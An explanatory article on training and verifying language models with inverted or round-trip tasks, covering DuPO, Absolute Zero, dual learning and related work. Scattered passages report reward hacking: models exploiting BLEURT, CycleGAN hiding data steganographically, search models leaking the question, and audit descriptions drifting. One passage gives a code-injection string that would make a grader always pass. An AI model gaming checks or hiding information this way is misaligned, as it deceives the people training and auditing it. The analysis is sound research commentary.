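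The leakage test catches problems that a search for the hidden number would miss. One problem asks how many ways 7 people can sit at a round table if no two of 3 named people are neighbours. If the 3 is hidden but the text still names Pierre, Rosa and Thomas, the number can be recovered by counting the names.

The comparison in step 5 can expose a false label, but it can't show that the answer is unique. Suppose the model finds only one of the several answers that fit the bus question. If it answers 15, the system rejects the problem, but only because 15 isn't the planted answer. If it takes the obvious shortcut of dividing 47 by 4 and rounding up, it gets 12, which matches the planted answer, and the problem passes. Tonya's problem has the same weakness, because 21 hamburgers of 4 ounces make exactly 84. The model in step 4 therefore has to search for a second answer after finding a plausible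 first one, and Zhao and colleagues don't measure how often it fails to.

The system produced an accepted inversion for 96 of 100 GSM8K problems, 176 of 180 from a benchmark that mixes arithmetic with common sense, and 56 of 60 from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. It succeeded on every problem from two other benchmarks. These rates include retries, during which the system can try every number in a problem, so many first attempts could have been rejected. The researchers do not report the number of rejections or break them down by reason, so the share of inversions with several answers remains unknown.

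### When models return the old answer

Zhao and colleagues used the accepted problems to test 20 open models. On GSM8K, the strongest did about equally well in both directions. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 96.6% on the originals and 96.5% on the inversions. The large gap that Deb and colleagues measured in 2023 has therefore closed for at least some models, although the two tests worded their questions differently.

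In some of the remaining mistakes, a model asked for the hidden number returned the original problem's answer instead, which the researchers call *answer anchoring*. This happened in 1.4% of responses on inverted GSM8K problems, 0.4% on the 2025 AIME, and 2.9% on MATH-500, a set of harder school competition problems. The rate tends to be lower on newer benchmarks, so the researchers suspect that models have memorized answers to the older ones, though they call their evidence only suggestive.

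At least some cases have a simpler explanation. An inverted problem states the original answer as one of its givens, so a model can repeat it without having seen the problem before. When the researchers skipped the rewriting in step 3, the text contained both the original question and the new one, and the rate on GSM8K rose to 5.7%, possibly because some models answered the original one. Models also returned the old answer in 1.8% of responses to GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers in GSM8K problems without inverting them. That is slightly more than for the rewritten inversions.

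Answer anchoring is usually a clear error that a forward check would catch. If a solver answered 4 to the bus question, each bus would have four seats, and 47 children would need 12 buses. One of the researchers' own examples is less clear. A model correctly derived the planted answer, −1, then rejected it as a negative number of feet and switched to the original answer, 20, using faulty arithmetic. The switch was a mistake, but if the question did ask for a length, −1 wasn't a valid answer either.

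The researchers also estimate each inverted problem's difficulty from the share of models' answers that miss the planted number. A problem with several valid answers would look hard on this measure, because the models would split their answers among them. Some of the AIME inversions rated as difficult could therefore be ill-posed, and readers can't tell from the published scores which ones are.

### What the training experiment can show

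In Zhao and colleagues' training experiment, models trained on inverted problems had the best or joint-best score in 14 of 24 comparisons. They beat models trained on duplicated problems in 17 comparisons by the researchers' count, but in 18 according to their table. Averaged over all 24, they scored 0.9 percentage points higher than models trained on duplicates and 0.7 points higher than models with no training. Training on duplicates slightly lowered the average score, which accounts for part of the 0.9-point lead.

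Half of the 14 best scores come from the two AIME sets, where all of these models scored below 4%. On the 2024 set, one small Llama model's score rose from 1.8% to 3.6% when inversions replaced duplicates. With 28 problems and ten attempts at each, that is 10 correct attempts instead of 5. The largest gain, from 36.1% to 41.4%, was on a multilingual version of GSM8K, but only one of the four models improved much there. On GSM8K itself, the source of the training problems, three of the four models scored higher with duplicates.

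The researchers report no error ranges. The results are consistent with a small benefit from inversion but don't establish one. Duplicates control for the number of training examples but not for their variety, so 1,000 new or rephrased problems might have helped as much. Yu and colleagues found that backward questions helped more than the same number of rephrased ones, which is stronger evidence on this point, though their comparison concerns imitation rather than reinforcement learning.

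The most important missing comparison for problems with several answers is a training run without the validity checker. Zhao and colleagues trained only on inversions that had passed it, so their experiment can't show whether the checker improved the solver or how much harm the rejected problems would have done. Some ill-posed problems may also have passed the checker, and the final scores don't measure how often the grader marked a correct answer wrong during training. To measure that, someone would have to find every valid answer to a sample of the training problems and regrade the solver's responses.

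## Code tasks that ask for an input

A second correct answer causes less trouble in programming tasks, because a computer can check any answer by running the original program on it. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training system that relies on this check and uses no tasks written by people. A single language model writes small Python programs, generates questions about them and learns from its attempts to answer. Each task has a program p, an input i, and the output o that Python returns when it runs p on i. In *deduction*, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output. *Abduction* inverts this task, so the solver sees the program and the output and has to find an input that produces that output.

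The bus question fits this format. The generator could propose a program that calculates the number of buses from the number of seats, with 12 as the input. Python would return 4, and the solver would have to find a number of seats that gives 4.

### Checking an input by running it

The system records the planted input but grades with a forward check, which runs the program p on the solver's input i′ and tests whether p(i′) = o. Zhao, Wu and colleagues chose this method because a program can produce the same output from different inputs. The solver's instructions ask for "one possible input", which indicates that any input producing o is acceptable.

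*CodeCrash* (2025), a test of how well models reason about code, similarly tells them that several answers may exist and asks for only one. In one example, a function joins two pieces of text into "banana", and the sample answer is "ba" and "nana". Six other answers are just as good, because a six-letter word can be cut in two in seven ways if one piece may be empty.

In Absolute Zero, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer in the right format earns −0.5. Exact-match grading would therefore have lowered the solver's reward for answering 14 to the bus question by 1.5 points. In one task the model wrote for itself, the program calculates the running totals of a list, looks for two totals that differ by a target number, and returns the earlier one. The recorded output was 1. After several failed attempts, the solver gave the list [2, −1, 1] and the target 1. The running totals are 2, 1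 and 2, and the last two differ by 1, so the program returns 1. The grader accepted this answer, although it differed from the planted input. The shorter list [1, 1] with the same target would also have worked.

A forward check can still accept answers that the developer didn't intend. In the bus question, 12.5 seats would pass unless the program rejected fractions. The grading code that Zhao, Wu and colleagues print also pastes the solver's text directly into a line of Python. An answer such as "1) or (True" would make the comparison always true, unless another part of the system screens answers first.

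Decimals can cause the opposite error. Python stores most decimal fractions only approximately, so it calculates 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004. Suppose a program adds two numbers, and the planted input is 0.3 and 0, which gives a recorded output of 0.3. The grader would reject 0.1 and 0.2 because it requires an exact match.

### Which programs qualify

Before a program enters the training data, the system checks three things. The program must run on the generator's input and return something without an error. It must not use any banned module, such as those for random numbers and the current time. It must also be *deterministic*, meaning that the same input always gives the same output.

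To test the last condition, the system runs the program twice on the generator's input and compares the results. This only approximates the definition, which covers every input and any number of runs. The researchers chose the approximation to save computing time. A program that tossed a coin would pass half the time if its source of randomness were missing from the list. Both runs also take place in the same Python session, so the test would miss values that change only between sessions, such as the number Python's built-in hash function assigns to a piece of text.

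If a program isn't deterministic, even the planted input can fail the forward check. Zhao, Wu and colleagues built one such task by hand as an informal demonstration. Its program takes a completed Sudoku board and hides 51 of the 81 cells at random, and the solver has to recover the board. The solver produced a completed board, noted that the hidden positions were random, and assumed that they would match. But there are more than 10²² ways to choose 51 cells, so a grader that reran the program would almost certainly hide different ones and reject the right board. A suitable grader would check that the board matches the visible digits and follows the rules of Sudoku.

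None of the three conditions requires a program to be one-to-one. A program can give the same output for almost every input and still have only one input that gives a particular other output. In another demonstration, the program returns True only for the pair of numbers that solves a logic puzzle, 4 and 13, and False for every other pair. Finding the input that gives True is hard, but almost any input gives False. The generator has little reason to write tasks that ask for an input giving False, because it gets no reward when the solver succeeds in all eight trial attempts. It also gets no reward when all eight fail, and otherwise its reward rises with the number of failures. With exact-match grading, though, a task with many valid inputs could look hard and earn the generator a high reward.

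In the system's third type of task, *induction*, the solver sees inputs and outputs and has to write the program. Infinitely many programs fit any finite set of examples, so the generator adds a message to guide the solver, and the grader also tests the program on examples that the solver hasn't seen. In one case, the program replaces each number in a list with another number and adds up the results. The message contains only an instruction to work out the rule. If the solver guesses that each number contributes a fixed amount to a sum, the five visible examples are enough to calculate all five amounts. But another rule that the message doesn't exclude could fit the same five examples and fail on the hidden ones.

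### What training on abduction achieved

Absolute Zero raised a seven-billion-parameter coding model's average score on programming and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2% to 50.4%, which was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on tasks that people had selected. Scores also rose on CRUXEval-I, a public benchmark that asks for inputs. The solver's answers grew longest in abduction, where it learned to try inputs until one worked.

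The evidence that abduction itself helped is weaker. Zhao, Wu and colleagues trained another seven-billion-parameter model with different mixtures of tasks:

| Training tasks | Programming average | Mathematics average |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 54.6% | 32.0% |
| Deduction and abduction | 54.2% | 33.3% |
| Deduction, abduction and induction | 55.2% | 38.4% |

Adding abduction raised the mathematics average by 1.3 points and lowered the programming average by 0.4. Adding induction made a much larger difference. The researchers conclude that every type of task is essential, but they did not isolate the effect of abduction by training a model on deduction and induction alone. All these runs used the forward check, so they also can't show how much worse exact-match grading would have been.

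### Asking for every input

In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*, Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025) use inverted tasks to find a correct program among a model's many attempts at a problem. The usual method is to choose the most common behaviour among the programs, but this fails when the model keeps making the same mistake. They therefore have the model also write programs for an inverted version of the problem, which usually needs a different algorithm. If a program for the original problem agrees with one for the inverted problem, both are more likely to be correct, because two faulty programs seldom agree by chance.

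They define several ways to invert a problem. The full *inverse* gives the output and asks for the whole input. In the bus problem, it would give the answer 4 and ask for both the number of children and the number of seats per bus, which has infinitely many solutions. A *partial inverse* also shows some of the input and asks for the rest, such as the number of seats per bus when 47 children need 4 buses. Hiding one number in a mathematics problem also produces a partial inverse. The *set-valued inverse* asks for every input that gives the output. If the 47 stays visible, the answer is 12, 13, 14 and 15.

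The natural test for an ordinary inverse is a round trip: if p solves the original problem and q solves the inverted one, then q(p(i)) should equal i. This test rejects correct programs when the inverted problem has several answers. Suppose p squares a number and q returns a square root of its input. Given 4, q can correctly return either 2 or −2, but the round trip fails for whichever one it doesn't return. The test would also accept a faulty p that doubles its input and a faulty q that halves it, since together they return every number unchanged.

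The set-valued inverse avoids this problem because q(4) is now the list −2 and 2. Dai and colleagues replace the round trip with three conditions:

1. Every input i is in q(p(i)), the list for its own output.
2. Every member of that list gives the same output as i.
3. The lists for two different outputs have no members in common.

With 47 children, each condition catches a different fault in the list of possible seat numbers:

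| Condition | Faulty list | Reason it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 13 and 14 seats for 4 buses | With 15 seats, the school also needs 4 buses |
| 2 | 12 to 16 seats for 4 buses | With 16 seats, the school needs only 3 buses |
| 3 | 5 seats for 9 buses | The correct list for 10 buses also contains 5 |

The first two conditions make the list complete and accurate for any output that p can produce. The third is needed for outputs that p never produces. For example, no whole number of seats leads to 9 buses, so the first two conditions don't cover the list for 9. But every number of seats already belongs to the list for some other number of buses, so by the third condition the list for 9 must be empty.

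Dai and colleagues proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that the full set of conditions pairs each possible behaviour of p with exactly one behaviour of q. To test what happens without this property, they removed the final condition from each of their checks. The probability that a passing program was correct fell by 23% on average.

### When the original task has several outputs

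Some problems allow more than one output for the same input. Dai and colleagues call these problems *inexact* and distinguish them from ambiguous ones. They cite an estimate that about 30% of programming contest problems are inexact.

Their simplest example accepts either i + 1 or i + 2 for the input i. Suppose p always returns i + 1. A correct set-valued inverse lists both 0 and 1 for the output 2, because 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 both equal 2. But p returns 1 rather than 2 for the input 0, so the second condition fails even though both programs are correct.

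The solution is to have the model write an *enumerator*, a program e that lists every valid output for an input. The enumerator and the set-valued inverse q should then describe the same pairs of inputs and outputs. Dai and colleagues check this in both directions. For every output o in e(i), the list q(o) must contain i, and for every input i in q(o), the list e(i) must contain o. If the enumerator omits i + 2, the second test fails, since q(2) contains 0 but e(0) contains only 1. If it wrongly adds i + 3, the first test fails, since e(0) contains 3 but q(3) doesn't contain 0.

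Once an enumerator e has passed, an ordinary program p is accepted if p(i) is in e(i) for every tested input i. The enumerator has to pass first because one that lists too many outputs would also accept faulty programs.

One contest problem gives a text with question marks and asks for letters to replace them so that the letters of a second text appear in the first, in order but possibly with gaps. If the first text is "??" and the second is "a", 51 answers are valid, including "aa" and "ab". GPT-4o wrote a correct program for this problem in only 7% of attempts, while its most common faulty program appeared in 23%. A vote would have chosen the faulty program, but the check with an enumerator found a correct one.

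The simple forward check is also limited for inexact problems, which allow more than one output for the same input. In Absolute Zero, the program defines the task, so running it is enough to check an answer. But if a developer starts from a problem in words and has one reference program, that program returns only one of the outputs the problem allows. Suppose it returns i + 1, and the inverted task asks which number could have led to 2. The planted answer is 1. If the problem also allows 2 as an output for 0, then 0 is correct too, but a forward check would reject it because the reference program returns 1 for 0. The grader has to check whether 2 is a valid output for 0, which may require a test written for that problem.

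### How reliable the checks were

In the revised version of their paper, Dai and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used 175 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that excludes inexact problems, and 31 contest problems with several valid outputs. The contest problems had no public tests, so they wrote a program by hand for each of the 31 to judge the answers.

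On LiveCodeBench, programs that passed one of the inversion checks were correct 14 to 17 percentage points more often than programs that passed the best alternative, a model-written condition on the output. Counting only the cases where each method selected a program, the researchers' method was right 7.5 points more often than a vote that selects a program only if at least half the attempts behave the same way. On the 31 inexact problems, the lead over this vote averaged about 10 points, but with so few problems it could be due to chance. The lead over choosing the most common behaviour was about 30 points, which is too large for chance to explain easily.

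With GPT-4o, the more reliable set-valued check took an average of 132 seconds and about 28,700 tokens, compared with 24 seconds and 8,800 tokens for a simple vote.

In 51% of the failures, the model could not solve the inverted problem. In another 15%, the model had written a faulty inverted problem, often because it left out a detail. For example, it shortened "the maximum value at any time" to "the maximum value", which a solver could take to mean the maximum at the end. These mistakes usually led the method to select nothing, which does less harm than selecting a faulty program.

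In 17% of the failures, the original and inverted programs shared a mistake, often because the inverted program contained a solution to the original problem. This is a natural way to write a set-valued inverse. To list every number of seats that requires 4 buses, a program can try each number and calculate how many buses it requires. If that calculation rounds down instead of up, the list will agree with a forward program that makes the same error. Another 15% occurred because the test inputs didn't expose a fault. The conditions apply to every input, but the researchers could test each program on only about two dozen valid ones.

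### Lists that are too long to write out

A set-valued inverse may have too many members to list. For example, infinitely many numbers of sweets leave 2 over when 8 children share them equally. Dai and colleagues let the program return part of the list and mark it as incomplete. The check counts a value on this list as present, but the result for a missing value is inconclusive because the program might have left it out.

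A condition passes only if none of its tests fails and fewer than a third are inconclusive. The researchers chose this limit after a small trial on another benchmark. A crash or timeout counts as a failure. Programs report invalid inputs separately, so that an input such as a negative number of seats isn't mistaken for a fault.

The limit can reject correct work. In the example with i + 1 and i + 2, suppose the inverse returns only the larger of the two possible inputs and marks its list as incomplete. For the input −1, the enumerator lists 0 and 1. The inverse's list for 0 contains −1, but its list for 1 contains only 0. One of the two tests is therefore inconclusive. This exceeds the limit, so the pair fails even though both programs are correct. But without a limit, an inverse could pass by marking every list as incomplete and returning almost nothing.

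### What a successful round trip proves

*A2RBench* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim for the ordinary round trip. Its system generates puzzles in which a solver sees examples of a transformation and has to apply the same rule to a new input. One model writes each rule as a program f, along with a program g meant to undo it. The system then tests whether g(f(x)) = x, a property called *cycle consistency*. Citing Hadamard, the paper presents a theorem that a task which passes this check is guaranteed to be well-posed.

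Part of the proof correctly shows that f is one-to-one if g always recovers the original input. If f gives the same output for two inputs, x₁ and x₂, then g(f(x₁)) = g(f(x₂)), so x₁ = x₂. But this requires g to recover *every* allowed input, and the system tests only the inputs that appear in the puzzle. According to the proof in the paper's appendix, the framework "assumes this property holds for the entire domain".

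The bus question shows how this assumption can hide a fault. Let f(x) be the number of buses for 47 children with x seats per bus, and let g(y) divide 47 by y and round up. If the test inputs are 6, 10, 12, 16 and 24, f returns 8, 5, 4, 3 and 2, and g recovers all five inputs. The check passes, although f isn't one-to-one. Testing 13 would have exposed the fault, because f returns 4 and g then returns 12. A successful check on some inputs proves only that those inputs have different outputs. To prove uniqueness, a developer would have to test every allowed input, which is easy for 1 to 60 seats, or prove that g reverses f in general.

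Ma and colleagues later test more inputs. They start with 72 rules, create up to nine further puzzles from each, including unusual cases such as empty lists, and repeat the check for every new puzzle. This makes a hidden fault less likely, but the tests still don't cover every possible input. The check also helps find programming errors. In one case it rejected a pair of programs because the second did not correctly undo a rotation of some text.

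The researchers exclude rules that give the same output for different inputs, such as keeping only the last digit of a number, because no program can recover the original. They argue that such rules can't be verified automatically. But Absolute Zero verifies answers to this kind of task by running the program forwards, and an inverse program that returns a set can list every possible original if the allowed numbers are limited. Automatic verification therefore needs a one-to-one rule only when it checks that a round trip returns the single original input.

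The theorem also concerns a different question from the one the solver faces. Any deterministic program gives one output for each input, so once the solver knows the rule, the answer is unique even if the rule has no inverse. But the solver has to infer the rule from examples. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that several rules can fit, and suggest preferring the simplest. In their example, [1, 2] becomes [2, 4] and [3, 4] becomes [6, 8]. Doubling every number turns [5, 6] into [10, 12], but a rule that doubles only numbers below 5 also fits both examples and leaves [5, 6] unchanged. Cycle consistency can't distinguish between these rules. The system instead asks another language model whether the examples are enough to work out the rule, so the uniqueness of the answer depends on the kind of judgement the theorem was meant to replace.

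## Reconstructing the question as a reward

A round trip can also supply the reward. The solver answers a question, a model tries to recover the question from that answer, and the solver earns a reward if the recovery succeeds. Checking the recovery requires only the original question, not an answer key. This suits tasks such as translation, where a sentence has many good translations and comparing against a single reference would penalize most of them.

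### Dual learning in translation

Text in one language is plentiful, but sentences paired with human translations are expensive. Xia, He and colleagues (2016), in *Dual Learning for Machine Translation*, therefore trained two models together on mostly unpaired text. One translates an English sentence s into a French sentence m, and the other translates m back into English. The reward for m is

r = α·L(m) + (1 − α)·log P(s | m).

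L(m) is a language model's score for how natural m is as French, and P(s | m) is the probability that the second translation model gives to the original sentence. The researchers set α to 0.005, which put most of the weight on recovering the original sentence. Training still needs the naturalness score, because without it the first model could leave the sentence in English, making it very easy to recover.

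Natural French can still be wrong. Suppose the English sentence mentions the bank of a river, and the first model writes "banque", the word for a financial bank. The second model translates "banque" as "bank", reproducing the original sentence. The right word, "rive", might come back as "shore" and receive a lower reward. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that a recipient who hasn't seen the original can judge whether the French sentence is natural but may be unable to judge whether it is correct.

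Dual learning started with models trained on 1.2 million translated pairs, a tenth of the available data. It raised the English-to-French score from 25.3 to 28.7 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. The French-to-English score rose from 22.3 to 27.5, matching an ordinary model trained on all 12 million pairs. But when the models translated English into French and back, the overlap with the original English rose much more, from 28.3 to 48.9. The gains needn't be equal, since the two measures compare different texts, but a gap this large suggests that the models partly adapted to each other instead of learning to translate better.

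### How DuPO splits the question

*DuPO* (She, Bao and colleagues, 2026) extended dual learning to tasks such as mathematics, where the answer reveals little about the question. For example, if a box contains 3 red and 5 blue balls, the total is 8. But 8 also answers "What is 10 − 2?" and infinitely many other questions, so no model could recover the original question from the answer alone.

A weak reverse model can also lower the reward for a correct answer. In the researchers' example, the solver correctly translates a sentence about a quick brown fox into German, but the reverse model translates "schnelle" back as "fast" instead of "quick". The solver loses reward because the reconstructed sentence differs from the original.

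To reduce both problems, She and colleagues split the question x into a known part x_k and an unknown part x_u. The reverse model receives x_k along with the solver's answer y, and has to recover only x_u. If it returns x̂_u, the reward is

r(x, y) ∝ exp(−λ·d(x_u, x̂_u)).

Here d is the distance between the original and the recovered part, and the positive number λ sets how quickly the reward falls as d grows.

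The simplest example is the sum A + B, with A known and B hidden from the reverse model. The solver answers C, and the reverse model calculates B′ = C − A. For 3 + 5, an answer of 8 gives 8 − 3 = 5, which matches B and earns the reward, while an answer of 9 gives 6 and doesn't. In mathematics, the distance between B and B′ is 0 if they are equal and 1 otherwise. One language model can do both tasks. The reverse task is the familiar problem with a hidden number, except that it contains the solver's unverified answer instead of a recorded one.

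The split matters less for translation, because in the researchers' example the reverse model still translates the whole sentence. An English sentence about the West losing touch with Greek thought begins "As knowledge of Greek declined". One Chinese translation, when translated back into English, matches the original almost word for word and scores 82 on BLEU. Another comes back as "As understanding of the Greek language gradually fades" and scores 16. She and colleagues interpret the low score as drift in meaning, but most of the difference is in the wording, as with "quick" and "fast".

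### What DuPO achieved

In the first version of the paper, from August 2025, She and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter translation model. Its average score over 756 pairings of source and target language rose by 2.13 points on COMET, a learned measure of translation quality. They also raised a four-billion-parameter model's average on three mathematics benchmarks by 6.4 points, from 77.2% to 83.6%. In the 2026 version, which adds a fourth benchmark, 6.4 points is the average gain across four models.

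The gains in mathematics are less precise than they look. The researchers say each score is an average over 32 attempts at every problem. But every score they report for these four models, before and after training, equals a whole number of solved problems out of 30 or 40, as if each problem had counted once. In that case, one AIME problem would be worth 3.3 points.

A comparison with ordinary RLVR provides better evidence. She and colleagues trained another model on the same questions, once with the recovery reward and once with rewards for matching the correct answers. Both runs improved at nearly the same rate and reached about 35% accuracy after 600 steps, so on these questions, at least, recovery was about as useful a training signal as the answer key.

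The method can also choose among a model's answers without any training. Like Jiang and colleagues' FOBAR, it keeps the answer that most often leads back to the hidden number, using eight attempts for each solution. This raised the four-billion-parameter model's average on two AIME sets by 9.3 points, from 68.4% to 77.7%. Nearly all the gain came from the 2024 set, where the score rose from 70.0% to 86.6%. The paper doesn't compare this method with a majority vote over the same solutions. FOBAR's lead over majority voting was far smaller than 9.3 points, so much of this gain may come from choosing among several solutions.

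### Does recovery show that the answer is right?

Let u* be the hidden value and y* = F(k, u*) the correct answer to the forward task. If the solver gives a different answer, y, then u* can't satisfy F(k, u) = y, because F(k, u*) is y*. An idealized reverse model that returned only values satisfying F(k, u) = y could therefore never recover u* from a wrong answer.

This argument assumes that the forward task has one correct answer and that the reverse model makes no mistakes. In practice, the reverse model is often the solver itself, so it may repeat the solver's mistake. In the original bus question, there are 47 children and 12 seats per bus, and the reverse model has to recover the 47. A solver that doesn't round up answers 3 11/12 buses. If the reverse model also ignores rounding, it multiplies 3 11/12 by 12 and gets exactly 47, so the wrong answer earns the reward. The same calculation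 turns the correct answer, 4, into 48, which earns nothing. Training would therefore make the correct answer less likely. The wrong answer is rewarded because it preserves the exact number of children, which is lost in rounding up.

Several answers can also lead back to the same hidden value if that value is easy to guess. In the problem about Dana's weekend pay, the hours worked on Friday don't affect the answer. Suppose Dana had worked 8 hours on Friday instead of 9. A reverse model asked for Friday's hours might guess 8, a normal working day, whatever pay the solver proposed. Every answer would then earn the reward. The same guess would make every answer fail with the original 9 hours, including the correct $169. The solver would learn nothing from GRPO in either case.

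Chance affects the reward more when the answer only partly determines the hidden value. Suppose the 12 seats are hidden and all 16 attempts in a GRPO group correctly answer 4 buses. For each attempt, a careful reverse model finds that 12, 13, 14 and 15 seats all fit and picks one at random. About four attempts then earn the reward, and the update suppresses the reasoning in the other twelve, even though their answers are also correct. This noise would tend to cancel out over many repetitions, but the unrounded answer, 3 11/12, would keep its advantage because 47 divided by 3 11/12 is exactly 12.

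Basing the reward on the probability of recovery, as in dual learning, makes it depend less on luck. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses such a reward for language models in chemistry. In the bus question, each correct answer would get credit for a probability of one quarter instead of being rewarded or not at random. A reverse model that ignored rounding would still give the wrong answer a probability close to 1.

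Recovery works much better when the forward step is easy to undo. One of She and colleagues' problems describes a triangle and asks for the product of two of its sides. Under the problem's conditions, the product is six times the radius of the circumscribed circle (13) times the radius of the inscribed circle (6), or 468. Given 468 and either radius, only one value of the other fits. The model recovered the hidden radius in 69.1% of attempts from the correct answer and never from two wrong ones, 108 and 312. If the reward depended on a single recovery attempt, about three in ten correct answers would still go unrewarded.

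### How DuPO selects the hidden part

The program that inverts the problems skips numbers in places such as subscripts, inequalities and the bases of powers. It replaces each remaining number with a made-up variable name and adds a question asking for its value. This produced 1.06 million inverted problems from about 319,000 distinct problems.

To filter them, a model writes 32 answers to each original problem and tries to recover the hidden number from them. An inverted problem stays in the data if it meets two conditions:

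1. Answerability: at least one of the sampled answers leads back to the hidden number.
2. Uniqueness: no more than one does.

The researchers then repeated the process with a second model and eight answers per problem.

The filter's uniqueness condition requires that only one of the sampled answers leads to the hidden number, whereas Hadamard's would require that only one number fits the correct answer. The filter's uniqueness condition removes Dana's problem if the model guesses 8 hours from every proposed amount, provided that the sample contains at least two different amounts. Its answerability condition removes the problem if the model never guesses the true number.

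But neither condition tests whether the successful answer is correct. For the bus question with 47 hidden, suppose the sampled answers are 3, 4 and 3 11/12, and the reverse model multiplies each by 12. Only 3 11/12 gives 47, so the question passes the filter, and training on it would reward only that wrong answer.

Removing the filter lowered the average score on three benchmarks from 43.1% to 39.5% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 84.7% to 79.3% for a 4-billion-parameter model. (Elsewhere, the paper reports a lower score for the larger model on one benchmark, which would reduce its loss from 5.4 points to about 4.) Before training, the averages were 35.8% and 77.2%. Recovery rewards therefore helped even without the filter, but the filter accounted for about half of the smaller model's gain and more than half of the larger one's. The filter also removes questions that the sampling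 models find too hard, so this experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from uniqueness.

### Hiding information to complete the round trip

A system can also pass a round trip by hiding a copy of the input in its output. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) found this in CycleGAN, a method for converting one kind of image into another. The researchers used about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network turns a photograph into a map, and another turns the map back into a photograph. Training rewards both networks for producing realistic images and for returning the original after the round trip.

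One photograph shows a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map shows only plain grey there, yet the dots reappear in the photograph made from the map. When Chu and colleagues increased the map's contrast, they found faint variations in areas that had looked uniform. Adding noise of about 1% of the brightness range changed the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did, and saving the map as a compressed JPEG destroyed it. The first network had stored details of the photograph in a signal too faint for people to see, which the second network had learned to decode.

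The researchers trace this behaviour to the lack of a unique inverse. Photographs with different roof colours or trees in different places can correspond to the same map. A normal map therefore can't identify the original photograph, but training required the networks to reproduce it. *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (2019) describes the same pressure to hide information and proposes using noise to destroy the hidden signal. Chu and colleagues suggest adding a separate channel to the map for the missing details, to reduce the incentive to hide them in the picture.

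DuPO's known part serves a similar purpose by giving the reverse model information that the answer lacks. A short numerical answer also has less room for a hidden message than an image does. But even one number can carry information that a correct answer would leave out, as in the answer "3 11/12 buses".

### Language models trained on round trips

Recent experiments with language models have produced both real improvements and shortcuts. In *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*, Attia and Fikri (2026) had a model translate English into one of six other languages and back. The reward measured how many short sequences of characters and words the returned sentence shared with the original. With the smaller of two models, the score for translation into Dyula, a West African language, rose from 18.0 to 22.5, and into Bhojpuri from 43.1 to 44.0. These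 scores were based on comparisons with human translations that the model had not trained on, so the gains reflect more than success at the round trip. Because they worried that nonsense might survive the round trip, the researchers also had separate language models score the translations' fluency, which improved in five of the six languages.

Rewarding the returned English with BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity, gave very different results. The model quickly found outputs that scored well on BLEURT, while the quality of its translations into Central Aymara collapsed. The round trip was the same, but the model had learned to exploit how BLEURT compared the two English sentences.

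An, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Search*, applied the idea to models that answer questions by searching for information. A separate model tries to reconstruct the question from the record of the search, and the reward is the similarity between the two questions. As An and colleagues explain, this approximates maximizing the *mutual information* between question and search, which is a measure of how much one reveals about the other. But a model can reveal the question completely by copying it into the search box. They therefore removed the final answer from the record and replaced names in the search queries with general labels, such as "location". They tested several versions on a seven-billion-parameter model:

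| What the reconstructing model receives | Average accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Queries, search results and final answer | 56.1% |
| Queries and search results | 54.5% |
| Search results only | 58.4% |
| Queries with names masked, and search results | 60.6% |

The best method without training scored 48.6%, so the leaks weakened the reward without making it useless. Training on correct answers scored 60.1%. Across three models, the masked version scored between 1.3 points below and 1.3 points above this kind of training. The reward never checks the final answer, so a model that found the right page but misread it would still receive the full reward. The results suggest this was not a major problem on these benchmarks.

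Researchers also use round trips to study what happens inside a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic, introduced *natural language autoencoders*, which describe a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) in words. One language model writes the description, another reconstructs the activations from it, and both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. Researchers use the descriptions to look for reasoning that doesn't appear in a model's answers.

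An accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a useful description. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) point out in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that the first model could also meet the objective by repeating the text that produced the activations. They tracked how well the descriptions revealed particular facts during 500 rounds of training. Every score rose in the first 100 rounds. After that, the descriptions became less useful for identifying the mathematical technique a model had used or the period in which a book was written, even though reconstruction kept improving. They suspect that training replaced details useful to an auditor with details that helped reconstruction more.

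For 50 further rounds, Bazzani and Mossing had another language model check the descriptions, rewarding true claims about the text and penalizing false ones. The share of accurate claims rose substantially, with little loss on most other tests. But when they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, which is an easy way to avoid false claims.

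## Reversed instructions and planted flaws

Developers also invert tasks that no program can compute in the forward direction, such as replying to an instruction or reviewing someone's work. These tasks have no definite set of solutions, and how much that matters depends on how the developer uses the planted answer.

### Writing an instruction for a finished reply

The web holds plenty of good writing but few instructions to go with it, so Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, had a model write the instructions. They trained it on 3,200 human-written pairs of instructions and replies to predict the instruction from the reply, then used it to write an instruction for each of 502,133 web passages. A second model, trained on the same 3,200 pairs to predict the reply from the instruction, scored the new pairs out of five. The researchers trained an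 improved model on the best ones, used it to rescore all the new pairs, and kept the 41,821 that scored at least 4.5.

Adding more of the new pairs kept improving a seven-billion-parameter model's ability to follow instructions only when the pairs had been selected this way. Li and colleagues blame the poor results without selection on both the uneven quality of web text and faults in the generated instructions. A single score covers both problems, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

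Researchers who work on *prompt recovery* have studied how far a reply identifies its instruction. They try to infer what someone asked a model from what the model wrote. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, define the task as finding any member of the set

X(y) = {x : S(P(· | x), y) ≤ ε}.

Here P(· | x) gives the probability of each possible reply to the prompt x, S measures how far those replies are from the observed reply y, and ε is a tolerance. This is the solution set of an inverted task, except that a prompt qualifies if it leads to a reply similar to y.

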